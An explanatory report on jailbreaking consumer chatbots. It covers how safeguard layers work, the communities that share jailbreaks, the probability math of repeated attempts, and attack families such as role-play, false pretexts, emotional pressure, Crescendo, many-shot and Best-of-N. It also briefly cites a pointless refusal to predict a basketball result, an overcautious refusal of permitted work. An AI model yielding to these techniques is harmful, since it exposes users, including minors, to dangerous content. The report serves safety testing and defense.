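# Jailbreaking consumer chatbots over long conversations: the communities, why safeguards weaken, and the risks to minors

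## What a jailbreak is and how a chatbot's safeguards work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. It can be a single message or a conversation of several hundred messages. The term comes from smartphone owners who "jailbroke" their phones to run software the manufacturer had not approved. Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude normally refuse to help with weapons or self-harm, and OpenAI sets tighter limits for users it believes to be under 18. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output, including the model's training, its instructions, filters and account limits.

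Published definitions mostly depend on intent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, likewise describes prompts designed to get around refusals. But a safeguard can use only text and account data, and the same words can come from a prankster or from a fifteen-year-old in trouble. A definition based on effect is more useful for someone testing a chatbot, because it applies whether or not the user meant to bypass its safeguards.

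A jailbreak is different from an ordinary wrong answer. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed at a task its developer wanted it to do well, and the remedy is to make it more accurate. OpenAI measures the two failures separately, with one test that uses conversations users flagged for factual errors and another that uses hostile prompts.

Using a model that has no safeguards is also not a jailbreak. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. NIST distinguishes this kind of access from that of a user who can only send messages. A harmful answer from such a model is not evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude behaves.

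### How the model produces a reply

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It has no memory of a chat between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model assembles one long text, containing the developer's instructions followed by the conversation so far, and the model continues it.

The chatbot's earlier answers therefore become part of its input, so if it adopted a character at turn 10 or conceded a point at turn 20, that text is still there when it replies at turn 22. A user who cannot change the developer's instructions can still shape much of the text that the next reply is based on, through their own messages and the answers they get the chatbot to write.

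NIST traces many of the weaknesses of language-model products to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. A developer's rule and a user's request to ignore it reach the model as text through the same channel. Training, rather than a technical barrier, makes the model give the rule more weight.

The context window is the most text a model can process at once. In current models it holds hundreds of pages, so a long conversation often fits in full. When a chat outgrows the window, the product has to drop or condense older messages, which may remove an early remark about the user's age or state of mind.

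At the start of a new chat, the window contains only the developer's instructions and whatever the product adds. Chat memory carries details from earlier chats into later ones, mainly for convenience. Users can often turn it off, and so can parents who link their account to a teenager's, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). A warning sign in one chat may therefore be missing from the text the model works from in the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a later request can look harmless without the earlier chat. OpenAI's remedy is the safety summary, a short, temporary note on signs of serious risk, which it keeps separate from general memory.

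### The layers, in the order a message meets them

The first layer of safeguards is the account. Before the model receives a message, the service may already have the user's stated age, a verified age, or an age predicted from behaviour and account data. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), a stated or verified age can switch on the teen version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI began rolling out in August 2026. OpenAI's stated policy is to apply the under-18 rules when it is not confident in its age estimate. OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers risky, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

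This layer does not identify who is actually typing. A child may be using a parent's account or may have entered an adult's date of birth. The error then affects the rest of the system, because OpenAI's stricter training on matters such as romantic role-play and eating disorders takes effect only when the service knows or predicts that the user is a minor.

The software also places the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. The chat window does not display them, though some developers publish theirs, as Anthropic did in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). These instructions can make a considerable difference to a model's safety. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at handling talk of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site, largely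 fixed the problem. A month later, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 on claude.ai with the same model accessed without a system prompt through the API, the interface programmers use. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai in both single-message and multi-turn tests.

Those statements give the direction of the effect but not its size. Anthropic's measurements of a different behaviour, acknowledging opposing points of view, give some idea of the size. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 41.4% of cases through the API and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness. A tester who uses the API without the consumer system prompt is therefore testing a different product from the one a teenager uses.

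A system prompt, however, does not detect anything. Unless another layer adds to it, its text stays the same as the conversation grows, so it makes up a much smaller share of the model's input at turn 200 than at turn 2.

Input filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each detecting one type of harm. When one detects a harm, the system can add instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. OpenAI describes an arrangement for GPT-6 Astra that uses less computation, in which a fast classifier checks only the topic and passes anything relevant to a slower model that decides whether to block.

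The OpenAI system covers biological, chemical and hacking risks. Chats about self-harm or sex may not pass through anything as elaborate. A filter that scores one message at a time will miss harm that arises only when several harmless messages are combined.

The message then reaches the model, which has itself been trained to refuse some requests. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. At this stage it also learns to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*: "you're just changing the way it expresses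 things". Newer training also aims to teach the model to help with the safe part of a request and leave out the rest.

Trained refusals are much more reliable in some models than in others. OpenAI tested them with its other safeguards switched off, using prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier versions of GPT. Across five sets of prompts on biology, violence and hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, between 91.5% and 98.3%. The low figures are weak evidence about everyday use, since OpenAI chose prompts on which older models fail. None of the five sets concerned self-harm or sexual content.

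The model has an advantage over a filter that scores single messages because it uses the whole conversation in its context window, but it still cannot check anything a user says about themselves. Its refusals are also probabilistic, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. OpenAI has acknowledged that refusals can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

Output filters check the reply, often while the model is still writing it. They can catch a harmful answer however the user got the model to produce it, provided the answer looks harmful. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it automatically blocks replies its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. It also conceded that some content had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious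 it was.

Safeguards can also fail when one filter checks only the question and another only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that users could exploit this by eliciting replies that look harmless unless read alongside the request. They replaced the two filters with a single classifier that scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Human testers then attacked both systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement. The replacement's rate was about half as high, but two successes are too few for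 a reliable comparison, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The reasoning for scoring replies in context still seems sound.

When a filter fires, the chatbot may switch to another model instead of visibly refusing. OpenAI has sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different model that it considers better suited to them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a switch to a less capable model after certain biology questions. This happened so often on harmless questions that the company reworked the filter and cut the switches by about 85%. A tester should record which model wrote each reply and whether a filter fired, where the product reveals this. Otherwise a safe answer from a substitute model will look like a success for the model under test.

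The last layer is account review, which happens after the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff who then look at the surrounding messages and at behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for closer investigation. Anthropic also condenses individual exchanges into summaries and searches those for patterns that no single chat would reveal. Reviewers have the widest view of any layer, but only of what the automated systems flag. They usually step in after the user has the answer, when a ban may still prevent further harmful replies.

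### Three users who reach the same answer

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that discusses crime novels and must never reveal the murderer.

Ana has found a forum where people compare ways of getting the chatbot to reveal the name. She isn't interested in the book. She tries one method after another and posts the one that works.

Ben left his mystery novel on a bus with forty pages to go. He asks the chatbot who did it, and it politely refuses. He explains that he lost the book, asks again, and asks whether it was at least someone from the village. On the fifth attempt the chatbot tells him, and it hasn't occurred to Ben that he is getting around a safeguard.

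Carla is upset because her favourite character has just died. She talks about him for an hour while the chatbot consoles her. She never asks for the ending, but around the eightieth turn the chatbot assures her that the gardener who killed him goes to prison.

All three chats end with the same disclosure, so a test that scores only the final reply will record three identical failures. The fixes, however, have little in common. Ana's messages resemble known attacks, so filters and account review could detect them. Each of Ben's messages looks ordinary, and the weakness is that the chatbot's refusal gives way on his fifth request. Carla made no request that the chatbot could have refused, so it would have had to keep track of where the conversation was going and recognize what it was about to disclose. If every simulated user in a test behaves like Ana, a chatbot could pass and still make the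 disclosure to users like Carla.

Developers already separate some of these cases. OpenAI uses models that act as attackers in its jailbreak tests, and has other tests for self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the risk. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can change course in conversations that have already become concerning.

Suppose the novelist sues. The bookshop would naturally argue that users broke its rules. Real chatbots have such rules; OpenAI's usage policies, for example, forbid attempts to circumvent its safeguards. This defence works well in Ana's case. It is much weaker in Ben's, because people ask again when they want something and a designer should expect that. In Carla's case, the bookshop has no violation to cite. Under NIST's definition, which depends on intent, only Ana carried out a jailbreak. A court could not tell the three cases apart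 from the sentence about the gardener alone. It would need the whole transcript and records of which filters were triggered and what the service knew about the account.

People also move between these roles within a single chat. If Carla had asked outright, been refused and then pasted in the method Ana posted, she would have deliberately jailbroken the chatbot while still upset. A reviewer who classified the chat by its method alone would put her in the same category as Ana.

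## Who shares jailbreaks, and why

Ana, the forum user in the bookshop example, has many real counterparts. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members when Reddit shut it down in December 2025. Most of them had probably never written a jailbreak. Research from 2023, when people shared jailbreaks mostly in public, describes a few dozen people who kept refining jailbreaks, several hundred who posted one and moved on, and a much larger audience.

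### From "Do Anything Now" to Discord

One of the first jailbreaks to spread widely told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts posted from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. They found fewer than ten jailbreaks from the first month. The earliest DAN prompt in their collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord, a chat service whose servers people join by invitation. The basic version stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking it.

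Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the website Jailbreak Chat. According to *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Albert gathered jailbreaks from Reddit and elsewhere and added his own. Visitors could submit more and vote on how well each one worked. The site stopped updating after May 2023, and Shen and colleagues found 79 jailbreaks on it. By then r/ChatGPTJailbreak was growing quickly. It had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data, and roughly 17 times as many at the end.

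The best-known Discord group is BASI, which the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter, or Pliny the Liberator, started with what Pliny called a handful of Twitter friends. Members set each other challenges, such as getting customized versions of ChatGPT to disclose their instructions. VentureBeat (2024) dates the group to May 2023, but in the same article, published a year after that date, Pliny said they had taken up jailbreaking only about nine months earlier. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a later podcast episode, put the membership at 40,000, which counts everyone who has joined, including people who only read.

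Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected each month came from Reddit and Discord. From September, websites for sharing prompts supplied more than 75%. Jailbreaks typically reached these websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Some users had also begun to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service and promote it in the older communities. Users of these services did not have to paste in a prompt, or even know what it contained.

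### A few regulars and many one-time posters

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums and six Discord servers. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks. When three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, they agreed almost perfectly.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most prolific was a Discord user who shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The prompts collected from r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from 183 accounts, just over 1% of the forum's members at the time. The true share may be higher, because the researchers extracted only prompts in a standard format.

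The paper also identifies 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts rather than groups of people. An algorithm grouped the prompts by how many edits it takes to turn one text into another. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters lasted 42 days on average and involved about two accounts each. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts. The researchers suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, since people share jailbreaks that work and write variants of them.

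To test how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 larger clusters and combined each prompt with 390 questions covering 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted. They tried each combination five times on each of six models. The attack success rate was the share of these attempts in which the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it. Five prompts had success rates above 0.95 on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

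That 2023 result is out of date, and it should be compared with how the models behaved without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the questions without one. The restricted uses included financial advice, legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models often supplied on request. OpenAI also improved its safeguards during the study. About 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time against the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023. However, changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Testing a chatbot with the exact prompts from a public collection may therefore show only that the developer has already seen them.

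Such a collection also leaves out much of what jailbreakers do, because a conversation that reaches the same result over 40 turns is harder to copy and vote on than a single block of text. According to Latent Space's summary of its interview with Pliny and John V, who co-founded the BASI server, multi-turn jailbreaks were obvious to hackers years before academics wrote about them. Their scarcity in public collections is only weak evidence that users do not try them.

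Many people can find a jailbreak without a forum, or at least could in the GPT-3.5 era. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 adults aged 18 to 45 to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, as detailed as possible. The researchers classed half of them as novices because they had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. Participants had unlimited attempts and saw no examples.

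Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for what they wanted, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Telling it to override its restrictions did not work either. Novices then often succeeded by inventing a pretext or giving the chatbot a role to play. Some said their request was meant to keep someone safe, and every participant who used this pretext got at least one detailed answer. It was missing from the researchers' classification of 448 jailbreaks found online.

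The self-rated experts tended to get more detailed answers and to succeed in more than one way, while some novices never succeeded. Forty-one experts imitated known jailbreaks, often reusing their character names. Familiarity with published jailbreaks probably helped, but self-rated experts may also differ from novices in other ways, such as patience.

Participants had to make each attempt in a separate chat, so the experiment does not show how far a novice would get by persisting in one conversation. Testers can still use it to design simulated users. A realistic novice starts with the plain question and improvises after a refusal, and only a minority of simulated users should start with a polished prompt.

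### What they want from it

Albert was drawn to the puzzle, and told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold felt "like you just unlocked that next level" of a video game. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, compared jailbreakers to the hobbyists who began manipulating telephone networks in the 1950s. She thought that most of what she saw was playful, but that people could use the same methods for worse purposes.

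Others are annoyed by refusals that seem pointless. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak because ChatGPT would not predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Albert thought a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote better imitations of Hemingway. Pliny told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." The jailbreak Pliny posted within hours of GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 made the model write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-ray images. Some people would seek such a diagnosis for reasons other than mischief.

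The prompts themselves make it clear that adult content is one motive. In tests by Shen and colleagues, pornography was among the three restricted uses for which jailbreaks worked best. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails without a jailbreak, but with one jailbreak prompt it refused, on the grounds that its only purpose was "satisfying men's desires". That prompt belonged to a cluster found only on the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. The BASI server also had a channel for adult material when VentureBeat visited it.

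Pliny also objects to the safeguards on principle. They told VentureBeat that filters are largely futile and removing the "chains" would serve freedom of information and make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. By the time of the Latent Space interview, Pliny and John V were also leading BT6, a group of 28 hackers chosen for skill and integrity. According to the podcast's summary, they consider guardrails "security theater" and believe real safety work happens outside the model.

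Some people earn money legitimately by finding jailbreaks. In 2024, Pliny was doing contract work that included red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. But Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic, objecting in part that the data from the challenge would not be public. Paid testing therefore misses some of the most skilled jailbreakers, and a developer that hears only from its contractors may not know the methods those jailbreakers use.

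Criminals sell services built on jailbroken chatbots. According to *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool that uses jailbroken Claude models to attack computer systems. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot advertised to criminals. It appeared in Google search results and publicly listed five price tiers. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

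Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports on Luciferus, a subscription service that can write malware. Its seller offers it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The market for such a service suggests that some criminals find jailbreaking the leading chatbots tedious enough to pay to avoid it.

It is unclear how common each motive is, because hobbyists give interviews far more often than criminals or young teenagers do. People can also use a jailbreak for purposes its writer did not intend. Yu and colleagues found four prompts that often drew detailed answers from three different models across many kinds of harmful request. Someone could use a prompt like that to get malware even if its writer posted it to get ruder jokes.

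### The removal of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned the forum on 18 December 2025. The notice that replaced it cited only Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb says usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, so the ban is not a finding that the forum caused harm. It is unclear how a forum about other companies' chatbots interferes with Reddit. PiunikaWeb reported speculation that the prompts might affect Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI, but the notice mentions no such deal. Around the same time, the social network X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking intended to override safety controls. Users who break them can lose their accounts.

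PiunikaWeb also reported that former members were filling Discord servers, without giving numbers. Earlier bans and protests on Reddit offer some guidance on what happens next. In June 2020 Reddit began a campaign against hate speech in which it banned nearly 7,000 forums. That August it reported an 18% drop in the number of users posting hateful content, according to The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*. The figure covers only Reddit, so the drop includes any users who moved to another site as well as those who stopped.

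Some users did move. *Community fission*, an account of groups that left Reddit, describes how the moderators of one forum banned in that campaign opened their own site a month later. The site was invitation-only but gained more than 1,600 users within weeks. 9to5Mac (2023) reported that when moderators encouraged members of a fashion forum to switch to Discord during a protest in 2023, only about 5,000 did, but they included many of the most prolific posters. This comparison is looser because the move was voluntary.

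If jailbreakers behave the same way, the ban will have driven away much of the community's casual audience but few of its regulars. It probably reduced the copying of jailbreaks more than the invention of new ones. Private servers also slow the spread of new jailbreaks. One cluster of prompts that Shen and colleagues followed took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. This delay protects teenagers who search the web for jailbreaks, but it also means that a jailbreak can circulate for months before developers outside the server see it. Testers who used to read r/ChatGPTJailbreak to find out what users were trying have also lost a convenient source.

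### Does open sharing make chatbots safer?

In 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." A company spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to test the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its rules. Pliny called publishing jailbreaks a public service and told VentureBeat that AI companies had warned but never banned them. Open sharing has also helped research, as the studies by Shen and Yu both depended on prompts that strangers had posted.

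The argument for sharing jailbreaks assumes that developers fix the ones they are shown, but Pliny's own account casts doubt on that. Pliny said in 2024 that, to their knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to revive one that had stopped working. If so, publication gave users a working method without giving the developer a lasting fix. The rewording experiment by Shen and colleagues is consistent with this account.

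A private report can lead to a faster repair. In June 2026 the US government learned of a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. On 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic announced that it was disabling the model for everyone to comply. By 1 July Fable 5 was back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). But few private reports come with that kind of government pressure. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organizations, but their submitted paper mentioned an acknowledgement from only one, the research group LMSYS. A researcher in that position might reasonably see publication as the only way to get a response.

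Critics of open sharing worry that it helps people who could not have found a jailbreak themselves. The results for novices in the study by Yu and colleagues suggest that there were fewer such people in the GPT-3.5 era than one might expect. The researchers also built an automated system that used a language model to rewrite failed jailbreaks. It turned 729 out of 766 into working ones, so an attacker with some programming skill did not need a forum either.

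Both results come from models that were much easier to jailbreak than today's. Human testers almost never got a serious attack past Anthropic's newer classifiers, described above. When jailbreaks are that hard to find, very few novices will discover one alone, so publishing a working one makes far more difference. The case against posting complete, working prompts is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, at least for the harms that developers guard against most heavily.

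Anthropic is developing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria as capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. If discoverability means how easily other people can find the method, posting a jailbreak makes it more severe. Anthropic has also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it covers only those related to hacking, so someone who finds that a chatbot's self-harm safeguards fail after 60 turns would have to report it another way.

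A jailbreaker can often provide most of the public benefit of disclosure without publishing the prompt. Announcing which model's safeguard failed, and for what kind of request, lets outsiders press the developer for a fix. Independent researchers need the full prompt to check the claim, but they can get it privately. Publishing it is easiest to justify after the developer has fixed the flaw or ignored the report.

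### When a famous jailbreak is less than it seems

Soon after Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted answers about hacking and chemistry, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of them. It said the rest contained general information already public and gave no meaningful help towards real harm. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

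Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Pliny's reputation depends on the opposite one. The point about the wrong model is at least plausible, because some of Anthropic's filters switch a conversation to a weaker model, and a user could easily mistake that model's answer for Fable 5's. Anthropic also distinguished between two kinds of jailbreak in its statement on the government's order, which concerned a separate finding. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a few answers in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. News of a jailbreak rarely makes clear which kind it is. When Anthropic made the statement, government testers, private organizations and its own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the company thought it likely that someone eventually would.

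A tester can check a claimed jailbreak by asking the chatbot the same question without it, since GPT-3.5 answered many supposedly forbidden questions anyway. Repeating the attempt in several new chats shows whether the result was luck. It also helps to consider what the answer would let someone do. Metz described a jailbreak that made ChatGPT explain how to pick a lock, which was a real failure, but that kind of explanation can be found in any library.

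That last test works well for hacking and weapons, where the danger lies in knowledge the user lacks, but poorly for self-harm and sexual role-play. A chatbot that encourages a distressed fifteen-year-old to see suicide as reasonable may not reveal any hard-to-find facts. Its reply would offer no meaningful uplift by the standard Anthropic applied to Pliny's examples, but it could still be the most dangerous one in the test.

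## How repeated prompting gets past a refusal

After a refusal, a user can try again in a new chat or keep talking in the same one, as Ben did in the bookshop example. Testers need to count these separately because earlier failed attempts are part of the model's input in a continuing chat but have no effect on it in a new chat with memory turned off.

### Fresh attempts at one request

Whether a chatbot refuses is partly a matter of chance, because the software usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. A model that nearly always refuses a given prompt will occasionally start to answer it instead, and it then tends to continue.

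Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the refusal, a user who tries once will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success is slightly better than even after 35 attempts and about 64% after 50.

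That calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. A tester who reports 2% has usually averaged over many different requests, and some may succeed far more often than others. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time, which still averages 2%. After 50 attempts at each request, the user would have an answer to 87% of the second half and none of the first, or about 44% of all requests.

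| Attempts at each request | Requests answered if all succeed 2% of the time | Requests answered if half never succeed and half succeed 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these two chatbots, even though with repeated attempts one eventually answers nearly every request and the other never answers more than half. The average success rate per attempt therefore cannot predict how often a persistent user will succeed. The 44% average also doesn't give the odds for any particular request to the second chatbot, which are either 87% or zero.

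The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that protection varied even between requests of the same type, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

If attempts are independent, the formula gives an upper limit on the share of requests answered for a given average success rate. The share reaches that limit only when all requests are equally likely to succeed. Real users can exceed it by learning from a failure and changing their approach, or fall well short of it because they get bored or the service bans them.

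The same problem affects published scores. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests. The remaining 8.5% could come from a small group of prompts that work every time, and repeating the whole set would then gain an attacker nothing. Or each prompt could work 8.5% of the time, so that nearly 60% of them would succeed at least once in ten tries. Testers can show which is closer to the truth by running every prompt several times and reporting the results for each one.

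Researchers call the automated form of this persistence Best-of-N sampling. A program sends up to N versions of one request, each with small random changes, and keeps any that succeed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues (2024) got leading models of the time to give harmful answers to most test requests by making thousands of attempts at each. Doing this by hand would be impractical for a teenager, but running the program takes little skill once someone has written it.

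The risk also depends on how many successes a user needs. OpenAI worries less about a single answer on biological weapons getting through one layer of safeguards, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. For example, if a project required five separate answers, and the attacker made 50 attempts at each with a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of getting all five would be only about 10%. But a single reply that encourages a distressed user to attempt suicide can be enough to cause harm. A safeguard failure rate that is tolerable for weapons projects may therefore be far too high for conversations about self-harm.

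### Persistence within one conversation

The formula breaks down when the user stays in one chat, because the chance of success can change from turn to turn. The general version multiplies the separate chances of failure. If p₁ is the chance of success at the first request, p₂ the chance at the second given that the first failed, and so on, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

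Suppose Ben's first request has a 1% chance of working, and the chance doubles each time he is refused and tries a new explanation. His fifth request would have a 16% chance, and his overall chance of learning the murderer's name within five requests would be about 28%. If the chance had stayed at 1%, the overall chance would be about 5%. These figures are invented, and a chatbot could also become firmer as a user presses it. A tester who asks only once would measure 1% whether the chance later rises, falls or stays the same.

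OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra combines the two kinds of persistence. Automated attackers probe the model over several turns, changing strategy in response to its answers. They get a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers it had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI again switched off its other safeguards for the test.

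This pass mark is much closer to a persistent user's experience than an average is. It still depends on how many turns each chat allows and how many chats are run, so a report that a chatbot "resisted multi-turn jailbreaks" means little unless it gives both numbers.

### What the methods exploit

Most known jailbreaks belong to a few families, which users often combine. In role-play and fiction, users have the model write in someone else's voice, so that harmful material appears as a character's words. The DAN prompts of 2023 worked this way. Users also claim a legitimate purpose, taking advantage of the fact that the model cannot check who is asking or why. The novices in the experiment by Yu and colleagues came up with this approach on their own.

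Disguised wording works when a model can interpret a request that its safeguards don't recognize. UK AISI notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

Emotional pressure exploits a chatbot's training to be sympathetic and helpful. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested emotional pressure and other persuasion techniques that people use on each other, and found that they often worked on the chatbots of the time.

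Gradual escalation works because a model tends to judge each request against the conversation that led up to it, so a small increase seems reasonable even when the full escalation would not. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, three Microsoft researchers, described a version in 2024 that they called Crescendo. The same year, Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that a long run of examples could also overcome a refusal. This method exploits the model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, and it became practical when context windows grew large enough to hold the examples.

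The success rates in these papers are out of date, since developers have trained later models against the published methods. The weaknesses these methods exploit are harder to remove because they come from abilities that make a chatbot useful, such as following a story, taking a user's word and responding to distress. Like Ben and Carla, people can also use these methods without meaning to, as when a frightened teenager begs for an answer.

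### How much effort current models demand

Some safeguards have become much harder to beat. UK AISI measures this by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours for the second because they had to invent a new one. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Still, by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

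The same model's safeguards can be far weaker on other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on UK AISI's work, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, told the Guardian that jailbreaking takes anywhere from minutes for mild material to days for the most dangerous.

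Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the attacker. But the gap between ten minutes and five hours on one model is too large to be explained by differences between attackers. Davies attributes it to companies' deliberate investment in protecting a few subjects. Greater intelligence seems to contribute much less. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company that moves its chatbot to a more intelligent model therefore cannot assume that the new version will be harder to jailbreak on self-harm.

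Most of the measurements from 2026 concern hacking. According to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, published in April, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but UK AISI could not check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

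OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in the later GPT-5.6 models that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI reports 200,000 hours for one part of the automated testing of GPT-6 Astra, but the two totals are hard to compare because the Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and newer attackers need less computing.

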